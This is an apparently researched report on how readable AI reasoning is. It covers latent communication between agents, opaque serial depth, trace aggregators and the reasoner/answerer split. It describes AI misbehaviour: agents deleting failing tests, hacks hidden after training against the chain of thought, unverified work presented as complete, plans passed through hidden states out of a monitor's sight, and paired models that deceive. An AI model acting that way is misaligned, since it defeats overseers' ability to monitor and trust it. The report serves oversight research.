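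Chembu and colleagues also asked models to plan as if something in the scene had changed, such as a traffic light turning red. One model's path barely changed in 98.7 percent of the 1,000 cases, and Alpamayo-1.5's barely changed in 34 percent. Alpamayo-1.5 changed its path appropriately in 16.8 percent of cases, sometimes even when its written answer disagreed with the path. The best model, WiseAD, changed its path appropriately in 48.7 percent. These cases test whether a description in the prompt affects the plan, which is a different but related question from whether the model's own reasoning affects it.

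A third result from the benchmark is much weaker evidence. Across 13 models, accuracy on questions about cause and effect had almost no correlation with error in the planned path (r = −0.1). Models that answered more accurately were not noticeably better planners, but this doesn't show whether any one model used its reasoning to plan.

The models differ in design, and some have no separate decoder. Passing text instead would not guarantee that the plan follows the reasoning if the planner also saw the road. With a shared cache, even the part of the plan that depends on the reasoner may depend on information missing from the written reasoning.

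### Agents and speech modules

Language-model agents can also share internal states directly instead of writing messages. The forum post *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?* discusses LatentMAS, a method for doing this that is faster and more efficient than using text. When agents have to communicate in text, a harmful plan can pass between them only if one agent writes it down, openly or in code. The post raises the concern that direct sharing removes this obstacle, so part of a plan formed in one agent could continue in another without appearing in any message.

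Some voice assistants use a milder version of the same design. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model writes the reply, and a speech module produces the audio from both the text and the model's hidden states. A monitor can still read the words, but the tone of voice may depend on information in the hidden states that a transcript doesn't show.

### How the depth of two models combines

One way to compare these hand-offs is by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a system can carry out without a readable step. For example, the reasoner could be Gemma 3 27B and the reader Gemma 3 4B, for which Brown-Cohen and colleagues give upper bounds of 11,662 and 6,206 operations, respectively.

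If the larger model passes on only text, every token it writes is a readable step. No hidden computation can then run through both models, so the depth of the system is the larger of the two:

max(11,662, 6,206) = 11,662.

If it instead passes on states from its last layer, a hidden computation can run through all of the larger model and continue through all of the smaller one. The bound for the system is then

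11,662 + 6,206 = 17,868,

which is about 53 percent higher. The true depth could be lower, because both figures are upper bounds. In practice, the two models would also need a small trained layer to convert one's states into a form the other can use, and this would add a little.

Repeated exchanges of internal states add more opaque serial depth. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that agents who communicate in text have the depth of a single pass, however long they talk, while for agents who exchange internal states, depth adds up along the longest chain of exchanges. If the two Gemma models took five turns each and passed on only last-layer states, the bound would be 5 × 17,868 = 89,340. With text, it would still be 11,662.

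These totals depend on what counts as one operation. Sheffield and colleagues allow each operation to do more, and count 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, compared with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490. The ratio between two designs' totals is therefore more informative than either total alone, if both are counted by the same rules.

Passing internal states to a second model doesn't always add that model's full depth to the computation. In an early version of Alpamayo, the reasoner and the decoder have 36 layers each, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026). *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that each decoder layer uses the cache from the matching layer of the reasoner. Information that has passed through ten layers of the reasoner therefore enters the decoder at the eleventh layer and has 26 layers left. The longest path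 through both models in one pass is about 36 layers rather than 72, the same as for the reasoner alone.

This is a weakness of the measure, because the decoder still receives a great deal that nobody can read. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) similarly warns that agents that share parts of their key-value caches may be able to communicate in ways people can't read while adding very little depth. Two copies of Gemma 3 27B that share caches layer by layer resemble one copy with a longer text, and doubling the text's length adds only 20 operations to the bound. Yet one copy could use something the other computed and never wrote down.

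The verifier head is another example. It adds only two small layers, but its score depends entirely on hidden states. Opaque serial depth limits how long a chain of unwritten reasoning can be, but it was not designed to measure how much unwritten information passes from one component to another.

Sheffield and colleagues suggest a second measure for systems of many agents, which counts all the computation among models without a readable step between them. A hundred agents that exchange only text count as a hundred separate systems, however many messages they send. If they exchange internal states, their computation is added together, even if the longest chain of computation is short.

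### Which steps count as readable?

All these calculations require a decision about what is readable. Sheffield and colleagues, who did their work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set three conditions:

- The model must first have learned to produce material that people can understand at that step, such as text, code or images.
- The step must not have gained other kinds of output, such as vectors or newly invented tokens.
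- Developers must not have changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data.

For clarity, they also state that training must not send error signals backwards through the step, as it does through the layers inside a network, although these conditions should already imply this. Such signals could gradually adjust the output to suit the next component, whether or not people can understand it.

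A written trace meets the conditions, but hidden states and key-value caches don't. Text would also fail if a developer trained one model to convert its internal states into long passages of text and another to convert the passages back. The passages might look like English, but they would fail the third condition because the words would serve mainly to store the internal states.

Whether a system meets the conditions depends on how developers build and train it, so this can be checked before training begins. But a step can meet the conditions and still be hard to read. For example, ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't disqualify a chain of thought, even if the text becomes garbled. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because they want a measure of architecture to use alongside direct tests of monitorability.

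DiffusionGemma, a Google model, shows how much the choice matters. It drafts a block of text all at once and revises it over as many as 48 steps, passing the draft and a set of vectors from each step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates the model's depth under two assumptions and compares it with the depth of the ordinary model DiffusionGemma was adapted from.

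| Model | Upper bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1.0 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the vectors | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

To find out which assumption was better, Engels and colleagues reduced the vectors to a few likely tokens at each position. The model kept its test scores when they retained only the eight most likely tokens, and also when they retained only tokens with a probability above 3 percent. With the 3 percent cutoff, most of the retained tokens matched or resembled the words that ended up at that position or nearby. Monitors also did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4.

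Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless count DiffusionGemma as having high depth, because its vectors break their second condition. Engels and colleagues tested one finished model, whose vectors are unusually easy to translate because they are weighted mixtures of ordinary tokens. They warn that different training, such as much more reinforcement learning, could make a later model's vectors harder to read. A rule based on design, like that of Sheffield and colleagues, would flag that later model in advance, but it also flags DiffusionGemma.

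Alpamayo's decoder raises the same problem. If nobody can interpret the unfinished plans between its ten steps, a hidden path could run through all ten passes, or about 360 layers. But each unfinished plan is only 128 numbers for acceleration and curvature, which an engineer could draw on a map. If those plans count as readable, the longest hidden path is about 36 layers. The cache would still be unreadable, so the reason for the plan could still be hidden.

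### Using internal states for oversight

Internal states can also give a monitor information that the text omits. *Reasoning Theater* used probes to show that DeepSeek-R1 can settle on an answer while still writing as though it were undecided. A bank could use a verifier head as a monitor without letting it make the decision. If the trace sounded confident but the head gave it a low score, the bank could send the case to a person.

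*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares models that write out their reasoning with models that replace the text with a few internal states. It concludes that monitorability depends more on the structure of the task and access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written. On this view, a system that passes internal states to the decision module might be easier to oversee than one that passes written reasoning, if the overseer can examine internal states only in the first system.

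Sheffield and colleagues are more doubtful. They think methods for interpreting internal states are too immature to replace chain-of-thought monitoring, and expect them to work less well on larger models. But they would exempt a tool that translates internal states into text, even though it could as much as triple a system's depth, if developers used it only to understand the model.

A successful probe can also be misleading. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a very small model on a task where the input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes on the model's internal states identified the target perfectly, with a ranking score of 1.0 at every depth. But probes on the model before this training and probes on the input alone also scored 1.0. A single feature that recorded whether the input contained a leak scored 0.99. The probes could have succeeded by detecting the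 leak, which would show nothing about how the model had learned to use it.

The compliance officer would face the same difficulty with the postcode. A probe might easily find it in the reasoner's states for every applicant, because it is in every file, but that would not tell her whose application it affected. To find out, she would have to change the postcode, keep the trace the same and see whether the decision changed.

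## What happens when an aggregator reads many reasoning traces?

An aggregator's answer depends on how the traces compare, and no single trace contains that comparison. A monitor that reads only one trace, even the one whose answer was chosen, gets an argument for an answer but can't tell why the system returned its final answer. How much the monitor misses depends on whether the aggregator counts answers, picks a trace or writes a new answer.

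### Counting the answers

Majority voting is the most widely used way of combining traces without a trained scorer, according to *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026). The reasoner writes N traces for the same question, software extracts the final answer aₙ from each, and the system returns

ŷ = mode(a₁, …, a_N),

the answer that occurs most often. The software also needs a rule for ties and a way to recognise equivalent answers. If it compares raw text, "1/2" and "0.5" split their votes.

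Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove what happens as N grows. Let p₁ be the probability that a single trace ends in the right answer, and p_k the probability that it ends in a particular wrong answer. If the right answer is the most likely one, the chance that the vote picks it approaches 1. If some wrong answer is more likely, that chance is at most

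e^(−N(√p_k − √p₁)²).

Suppose each trace independently has a 30 percent chance of reaching the right answer and a 50 percent chance of reaching the same wrong one. The chance that a vote picks the right answer is then at most 82 percent with 8 traces, 20 percent with 64 and 0.15 percent with 256. Adding votes makes the system more likely to return the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right.

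Using several different agents doesn't necessarily help. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that agents often share training data, biases and cues in their prompts, so several can give the same wrong rationale. They call this confabulation consensus. In the loan example, a six-to-two vote for approval shows what the reasoner tends to conclude from the file, which is much weaker evidence than six separate checks would be.

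Voting also works badly when there are many reasonable things to do next. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes agents that sample several actions at each step, group similar ones and carry out the action with the most votes. Their success rate on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites, fell from 22.6 to 15.1 percent as the number of sampled actions rose. At some steps, the votes were spread over many actions with no clear winner.

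### Returning the trace with the highest score

In selection, often called best-of-N, a reward model or judge gives each trace Rₙ a score r(x, Rₙ) for the question x. The system finds

n* = argmaxₙ r(x, Rₙ)

and returns the answer from trace n*. An earlier section covered what such scores respond to. With many traces, the scorer also has more opportunities to make a mistake, and a single large one can decide the result.

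Nguyen and colleagues assume that the scores for each answer follow a normal distribution, and show that with enough traces, the answer with the most variable scores wins, even if the right answer has a higher average score. The highest of many scores tends to come from the widest distribution, so a scorer that is right on average can still pick the wrong trace.

Adding up the scores for each answer is less sensitive to a single unusually high score than picking the answer with the highest score. With enough traces, the winner is the answer with the largest product of its probability of appearing in a trace and its average score. A right answer that appears in 30 percent of traces with an average score of 0.8 gets 0.24, and beats a wrong one that appears in 50 percent with an average of 0.4, which gets 0.20. This only helps if the scorer rates right answers higher than wrong ones.

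### The arithmetic of selection

Selection can turn a rare behaviour into a common one. Suppose that one in a hundred of a coding agent's traces deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, and that the scorer always prefers such traces because their final reports look cleaner. The system then returns the bad action whenever at least one of the N traces contains it, which has probability

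1 − (1 − 0.01)^N.

| Traces | Chance of returning the bad action | Most information the choice can add | Bound on distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 bits | 0 nats |
| 4 | 3.9% | 2 bits | 0.64 nats |
| 16 | 14.9% | 4 bits | 1.84 nats |
| 64 | 47.4% | 6 bits | 3.17 nats |

An evaluation of the reasoner alone would measure the 1 percent in the first row. The other rows show the worst case. A scorer with no preference would return the bad action 1 percent of the time at any N, and a scorer that always ranked the bad action last would return it only if every trace contained it. Under majority voting with 16 independent traces, the bad action would have roughly a one in a hundred trillion chance of winning an outright majority.

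A selector that chooses among N reasoning traces adds at most log₂ N bits to the output, because a number from 1 to N is enough to record its choice. With 64 traces, the limit is six bits, which is too few to hold a hidden plan. Anything harmful in the output must already have been in a trace that the reasoner wrote, where a monitor could have found it. The selector can add more information if an agent uses it at every step, since 100 choices among 16 traces allow up to 400 bits.

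The last column measures how far selection moves the system's outputs away from the reasoner's usual ones. The measure is Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the outputs the system returns, of the logarithm of how much more probable selection made each one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 64, this is 4.159 − 0.984 = 3.17 nats, or about 4.6 bits.

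Selection can be unsafe even when this measure is low. Suppose the scorer in the example picks the bad action whenever any trace leads to it, and otherwise chooses at random. With 64 traces, the shift is about 1.5 nats, less than half the bound, but the bad action becomes 47 times as common.

### Training a model to combine solutions

In synthesis, a model reads all the candidates and writes a new answer. Zhao and colleagues' aggregator, AggLM, which an earlier section compared with voting on one competition, learns to do this by reinforcement learning:

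1. Qwen3-1.7B writes 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems. Software divides them into 16 sets of eight.
2. A set counts as hard if its most common answer is wrong, and as easy otherwise. The researchers keep every hard set and add half as many easy ones.
3. A second copy of the model receives the problem, the eight solutions and a warning that any, all or none of them may be correct. It writes eight attempts at a final solution.
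4. An attempt earns 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes attempts that score above the average of their group more likely.

The balance between hard and easy sets in the second step makes a large difference. Without training, the aggregator scored 63.6 percent on the 2024 AIME. Training raised its score to 70.7 percent with this mixture, but only to 64.2 percent with hard sets alone and 66.2 percent with all the easy sets included. Zhao and colleagues explain that hard sets alone produce too few rewards to learn from, while too many easy ones give the model little practice at overruling a majority.

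The next table gives accuracy in percent on that competition and on two years of HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. Each method received eight solutions from Qwen3-1.7B.

| Method | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 50.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Majority vote | 67.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Highest score from a 72B reward model | 56.6 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
| Vote weighted by those scores | 62.3 | 27.6 | 18.0 |
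| Untrained aggregator | 63.6 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| AggLM | 70.7 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| At least one of the eight is right | 76.5 | 36.7 | 44.3 |

Zhao and colleagues give no overall rate at which AggLM recovers a right answer that most candidates missed, but the table allows an estimate. On AIME 2024, a right answer was available but lost the vote in about 8.6 percent of cases. AggLM scored 2.8 points higher than voting, equal to about a third of those cases. The equivalent share is 27 percent on AIME 2025, 57 percent on HMMT 2024 and 30 percent on HMMT 2025. These are net figures, since AggLM sometimes overrules a majority that was right and sometimes finds an answer that no candidate gave. Its advantage was largest when the most common answer had few votes, and it matched voting when the majority was large.

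Zhao and colleagues give their aggregator, AggLM, only the finished solution that follows each trace's thinking, because eight full traces of about 10,000 tokens each would not fit in its 16,384-token prompt. A chain-of-thought monitor would read the thinking itself, so anything suspicious it finds there may not have reached the aggregator.

Larger models can combine traces without special training. *HeavySkill* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, studies "heavy thinking", in which a model reads a trimmed and shuffled set of traces and deliberates before answering. The paper lists Kimi K2 and LongCat-Flash-Thinking among the systems that work this way. On BeyondAIME, a harder set of competition problems, heavy thinking with eight traces raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 83 percent under voting to 92 percent, and GPT-5's from 67 to 79.5. Claude 4.5 did slightly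 better under voting, with 66 percent against 63.3.

### Combining the traces or starting again?

An aggregator that gives a right answer found in none of the candidates may have combined their useful parts, or it may have solved the problem from scratch. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, separated these explanations by giving the same model each problem without the candidates. The study used Qwen3-4B on AIME and HMMT problems, with four candidates in each set.

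| Right candidates among the four | Majority vote | Aggregator | Fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15.5% | 27.7% |
| One | 15.6% | 67.2% | 43.0% |
| Two or more | 96.0% | 88.7% | 59.7% |

When every candidate was wrong, the aggregator still solved some problems, but it would have solved more without reading the candidates. When two or more candidates were right, reading them helped a lot, though simple voting did at least as well. Aggregation looks best when exactly one candidate was right, but its advantage over a fresh attempt in that case is not statistically significant.

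Much of the candidates' influence on the aggregator seems to come from their stated answers. In the AIME sets where every candidate was wrong, 84.5 percent of the aggregator's wrong answers matched a candidate's answer, compared with 37.1 percent for fresh attempts, which could match only by coincidence. In a separate test, Farmanfarmaian kept the candidates' reasoning but replaced their stated answers with other wrong ones. The aggregator became 6.8 percentage points more likely to give one of the substituted answers.

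When two or more candidates were right, showing the aggregator their reasoning seemed at first to add 16 points over showing the answers alone. That advantage fell to 0.8 points when Farmanfarmaian marked each response by its last answer instead of its first. In those cases, the aggregator may have been doing something close to voting, even though it was given the reasoning.

The aggregator could combine partial results when a task required it. On an artificial task where the answer was the sum of two numbers, each given by a different wrong candidate, it succeeded 77 percent of the time. A fresh attempt and a version that saw only the candidates' answers never succeeded. These results come from one small model that was not trained to aggregate, and the candidates stopped at their first answer, so a trained or larger aggregator may use reasoning better.

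Even with a trained aggregator, it can be hard to tell whether it combined the candidates' work or solved the problem afresh. Zhao and colleagues present a geometry problem that AggLM answered correctly, with 510, although every candidate was wrong. They describe this as combining useful strategies from the candidates. But in the published part of its reasoning, AggLM calculates 510, then writes that the other solutions disagree and raises the possibility that 508, a candidate's answer, is right. That looks at least as much like a fresh solution. AggLM wrote that it was "not sure", but its final solution presents 510 without mentioning the doubt or the disagreement.

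A more recent method removes the traces from the aggregator's input. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add a small set of weights to the model and briefly train them on each question's traces. The model then answers from the question alone. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this method scored about 10 points higher than a long fresh attempt when a minority of the traces were right, and 4.5 points lower when all were wrong, much as in Farmanfarmaian's experiment.

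The method is harder to monitor than ordinary synthesis. The traces are readable, but they affect the answer through numbers in the adapter that nobody can interpret. To find out what one trace contributed, an auditor would have to repeat the training without it.

### Trusting tools over reasoning

Agents that search the web or run programs produce traces with hundreds of steps, which mix the model's thinking with its tool calls and their results. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, built AggAgent, an aggregator that inspects parts of these traces instead of reading them in full. It first retrieves the final answer from each of eight runs. It can then search a run for a keyword and read up to five consecutive steps before submitting its own answer.

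AggAgent's prompt states, "Tool results are ground truth; agent reasoning is not." One run with a clear tool result should therefore count for more than many runs that reached a different answer through reasoning. When runs disagree, AggAgent must check at least one important claim against the record before it finishes.

Averaged over six sets of search and research tasks, AggAgent scored 13 to 18 points higher than a single run, depending on the model, and 2.4 to 5.3 points higher than an aggregator that read only the final answers. It added about 6 percent to the cost of the eight runs it combined. A version that picked the best run instead of writing a new answer was competitive on some search tasks but much worse on long research reports, where the good material was spread over several runs.

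Hiding the runs' thinking from AggAgent lowered its average score only slightly, by 2.8 points with the smallest model, 1.3 with the middle one and 0.03 with the largest. The thinking still mattered earlier, because it led each agent to the searches it ran. But the text that a chain-of-thought monitor reads had little direct influence on the final step, especially with the largest model.

This partly helps oversight, because a monitor can compare a search result with the claim that rests on it, which is easier than judging whether a passage of reasoning is sincere. But the monitor must still check how AggAgent interprets the evidence. Lee and colleagues examined 19 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, that AggAgent got wrong although one of the runs was right. In about two thirds of them, AggAgent found the right information but then misread or ignored it.

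AggAgent's published explanation is a poor guide to how it decided. Its prompt requires an explanation that makes sense to someone who never saw the runs, and gives "Trajectory 2 had the right answer so I chose it" as an example of what not to write. AggAgent must describe how it weighed the runs in a separate field. A monitor should read that field, with the same caution it would apply to a judge's critique.

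### What the traces can tell a monitor

The table shows what a monitor can conclude if it has one arbitrary trace, the chosen trace or the full set.

| Mechanism | One trace | The chosen trace | All the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | One argument and one vote | There isn't one, because several traces may share the winning answer | The exact decision, by recounting the votes |
| Selection | Something the system could return, but not how likely it is to do so | The full argument attached to the answer, but not why it won | What the scorer rejected, and the decision itself if the monitor can rerun the scorer |
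| Synthesis | Material the aggregator may have used | There usually isn't one, and the answer may be in no trace | What the aggregator could have borrowed, but not what it added |

Voting is the easiest to reconstruct, but the traces that reach the winning answer may do so for different reasons. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) merges the steps of several traces into one graph. In its comparison, alternative lines of reasoning that reached the same answer as the main one typically shared only 29 percent of their steps with it. The bank's six approvals could also have different reasons, in which case a monitor that read one trace would learn little about the other five.

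When the aggregator selects one trace, that trace can't contain the reason it was chosen, because the reasoner wrote it before any scoring and without seeing the other traces. Suppose the winning refusal in the loan example scored 0.71 and the best approval scored 0.69. On another run, the reasoner might write an approval that scores 0.75, and the same refusal would lose.

A judge could supply the missing reason by writing a critique, but some designers deliberately leave this out. *PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) combines four agents that approach a problem in different ways. On Humanity's Last Exam, its selector reads the agents' answers and rationales and picks one, under instructions not to write any further deliberation. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 49.9 percent, compared with 48.4 for the best single agent and 56.0 for a perfect selector. Kankariya and Arık credit the improvement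 to the instruction not to deliberate, because a selector that deliberates may over-analyse and reject good answers. If they are right, asking the selector for reasons could make it less accurate.

Reading only the chosen traces can also give a false picture of the reasoner. Suppose the bank's reasoner openly cites the postcode in three out of ten traces, and the reward model scores those traces below the others. With eight traces per application, the chosen one cites the postcode only if all eight do, which happens about once in 15,000 applications. The compliance officer could read thousands of chosen traces and conclude that the reasoner never considers postcodes, even though many of the discarded traces cite them openly.

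For synthesis, the most useful text is the aggregator's own chain of thought, if it writes one and the developer keeps it, but this may leave out much of the argument. In Farmanfarmaian's all-wrong sets, the aggregator wrote about 1,700 tokens per problem, compared with 8,300 for a fresh attempt, and AggLM writes about a third as much as the reasoner. A monitor may therefore need to read the candidate traces to follow the argument, and the aggregator's reasoning to see what the aggregator did with it. Users usually see neither, and the *HeavySkill* instructions keep the comparison of traces out of the final response.

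Training the reasoner and aggregator together makes a single trace even less representative of the system's final decision. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes ParaGator, which trains the reasoner to produce sets of solutions with at least one right answer, and the aggregator to produce a right final answer. This encourages the reasoner to vary its solutions and try long shots that it might have avoided if every attempt had to succeed alone. A strange trace may be a useful experiment that the aggregator will discard, so a monitor can't treat it as a sign of what the system is about to do.

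### When traces disagree

A monitor that reads several traces is also more likely to notice a problem. If the reasoner mentions the branch manager's note in one trace out of five, a monitor that reads a single trace has a 20 percent chance of seeing it. With eight independent traces, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 percent.

Disagreement between traces can also help a person find an error. *Reasoning Consensus* gives the example of a tax rule about "a son or daughter of a brother or sister of the taxpayer". The question was whether Alice is related to Bob in this way. Eight of twelve traces reached the wrong answer, no, based on the assumption that Alice was the taxpayer. The other four correctly identified Alice as the daughter of Bob's brother. A vote shows only an eight-to-four majority for the wrong answer, whereas the merged graph shows the single step where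 the traces diverge. A person can check that step without reading all twelve traces.

Yang and colleagues automate this kind of check with AgentAuditor, which divides traces into steps, merges matching steps and finds where the traces branch. At each branch, a model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each side, then decides which side has better support. Models tend to favour the side with more traces, so the researchers trained theirs on examples where the number of traces was not a reliable guide.

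When most agents were wrong but at least one was right, a case majority voting always gets wrong, AgentAuditor chose the right answer 65 percent of the time on school mathematics problems and 82 percent on harder competition problems. An aggregator that overrules majorities can also overrule correct ones, but overall accuracy was still about 3 points higher than with voting. The agents in these tests were small models.

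Comparing traces can reveal an error only if some of the traces avoid it. If the postcode pushes all eight of the reasoner's traces towards refusal, and all eight discuss only the missed payments, an auditor has no divergence to examine. The officer would see eight consistent arguments and might reasonably, but wrongly, be reassured by their agreement.

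## Can splitting the reasoner from the answerer keep the reasoning honest?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, has proposed separating reasoning from answering to keep the reasoning honest, whereas the systems in the earlier sections do it mostly to get better answers or save computation. In his proposal, one model reasons and never gets feedback on how its reasoning looks. A second, weaker model writes the answer that users see and gets all the training on tone and presentation. This should remove one common source of pressure on the reasoning. It doesn't stop the reasoner from planning something harmful, though, and the training may teach the answerer to leave the plan out of the answer.

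### How the split is meant to work

Kokotajlo calls the two models the mind and the face. The mind is the developer's best model, which reasons at length and reaches a conclusion. The face reads the reasoning and the conclusion, then writes a reply that people or reward models will rate highly. Kokotajlo first called the mind the shoggoth. A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and people joke online by drawing language models as one wearing a smiling mask.

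The two models need separate weights because training on answers can spread to the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that rewarding a model for good-looking answers can put pressure on its chain of thought, even if nobody grades the chain of thought, when the same weights produce both. An ordinary model writes both the trace r and the answer y with one set of weights, θ, so a reward for the answer's appearance may change the trace too. A model that learns to avoid blunt admissions in its answers may start avoiding them in its reasoning too. In the split system,

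r ~ p_θ(r | x) and y ~ p_φ(y | x, r),

and the reward for appearance changes only φ. For any given question, the reasoner is exactly as likely to write each trace as it was before. Rewarding only the final output can still shape the reasoning if the reasoner earns its own reward through what the answerer achieves.

At the bank, a reasoner might write bluntly that the applicant's postcode has a high default rate and that this is enough to decide the application. Customers shouldn't receive a letter that says this, so the bank trains its system to write tactful ones. If a single model writes both the reasoning and the letter, it may also learn to reason tactfully, and the postcode may disappear from the trace while still affecting the decision. With the split, the answerer writes the tactful letter and the compliance officer can still read the reasoner's blunt version.

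Developers already accept part of this argument. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company put no direct training pressure on the reasoning of these two open models. The reasoning can therefore contain invented facts and language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies, so the company advises developers to filter, moderate or summarise it before showing it to users. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of leading developers, recommends that companies prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice". It also declines to recommend publishing the reasoning, because an audience would create pressure to sanitise it. Kokotajlo's answerer would be the part of the system that developers are free to sanitise.

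### What happens when training reaches the reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

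If the 26 percent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, including 11 the model didn't mention, there were 126 at the end, including 46 it didn't mention. The number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because it mixes two different measures, but it suggests that someone who tracked the model's honesty by counting incriminating words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

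In a comparable run after Google had stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and not part of any production model, which limits what it shows about Gemini 4 Argon.

Anthropic made a similar mistake in models that it released. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents:

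- A technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8 percent of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time.
- An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01 percent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.
- Opus 4's training also exposed its reasoning, apparently because the company had not settled whether it wanted to avoid this.

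Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward function receives would probably have caught the largest error. If 8 percent of samples are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9 percent. The same inspection would catch the smaller error at most about 1 percent of the time. An automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a sample and checks whether the reward changes would do better.

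OpenAI has also accidentally graded models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, published in May 2026, reports that the accidents did not affect GPT-5.5 and that the company found no clear loss of monitorability in the models they did affect. OpenAI can't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects enough pressure of this kind to damage monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judges that this evidence removes about 80 percent of the extra concern the incidents would otherwise have raised.

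Google's run and OpenAI's investigation may have produced different results because their graders judged different things. Google's penalty targeted the behaviour that the reasoning disclosed, so the model could easily avoid it by leaving out the disclosure. A model has much less to gain from leaving things out of its reasoning if the grader sees that reasoning but is judging something else, such as whether a sum is right.

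### Would a split have prevented the accidents?

A split would have helped with only some of them. If a faulty grader trains only the answerer, showing it the trace doesn't harm the reasoner, because the grader can't change the reasoner's weights. But a penalty for shortcuts has to train whichever model does the work, and on a programming task that would usually be the reasoner. If that grader receives the trace by mistake, the reasoner can learn not to mention its shortcuts there, as Google's model did. So a developer with a split system would still have to check what each reward function receives.

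The split looks more useful against the effects of ordinary, intended training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents are not the main reason. He suspects that the models don't distinguish strongly between thinking and output space, and sometimes do their thinking in the output. Training on the output would then also affect the thinking. If he is right, much of the pressure on the reasoning arises because the reasoner and the answerer share weights, which they would not do under Kokotajlo's proposal.

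Giving the reasoner and the answerer separate weights would not remove habits the reasoner already has. Developers often start a new model's reasoning training with examples from older models, and Redwood Research warns that the new model could partly inherit the older models' obscured reasoning.

### An honest trace beside a misleading answer

Protecting the trace does not make the answer more honest. Even a single model sometimes reasons candidly and then gives an answer that doesn't match, which Bakker and Anwar call decoupling. In the rare cases where GPT-5.6 Sol, one of their examples, promises future work it can't do, its reasoning often includes a plan to avoid such promises, yet the final response still subtly makes one. The model also recognises in its reasoning that a tool is unavailable and considers explaining this, but may then present unverified work as completed.

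*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured a related gap between thinking and answers in open models whose prompts contained misleading hints. When a model's thinking acknowledged that the hint had influenced it, the answer left this out in 55.4 percent of cases. Only the answer mentioned the hint in 0.5 percent of cases. In 11.8 percent of the influenced cases, neither text mentioned it.

So the reasoning is usually more candid than the answer, and the paper suggests that monitors flag any difference between them as possibly omitted reasoning. A split system would make that rule harder to use, because the developer trains the answerer to depart from the reasoner's style. The bank's letter should leave out the reasoner's rude remarks about the applicant's spending, but it should mention the postcode if that was why the bank refused. The compliance officer would need a monitor that can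 tell tact from concealment, which a simple comparison of the two texts can't do.

### Demski's objections

AI safety researcher Abram Demski has argued against relying on the split in *Why Don't We Just… Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?* and related forum comments. The debate began after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. Demski's most basic objection is that the two models may learn to deceive as a pair, with the reasoner openly planning to mislead the user and the answerer concealing the plan. Although neither model carries out the whole deception, a developer who uses the pair to supervise the training of a later model faces the same danger as with a single deceptive model.

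Splitting the reasoner from the answerer does give an overseer something to find, since an open plan to deceive now appears alongside the misleading answer. Demski accepts this, and compares the reasoning trace to the diary of a child who has no reason to think a parent reads it. The child may or may not write down lies that the parent would never otherwise have discovered, but a lie detector that works only sometimes is better than none.

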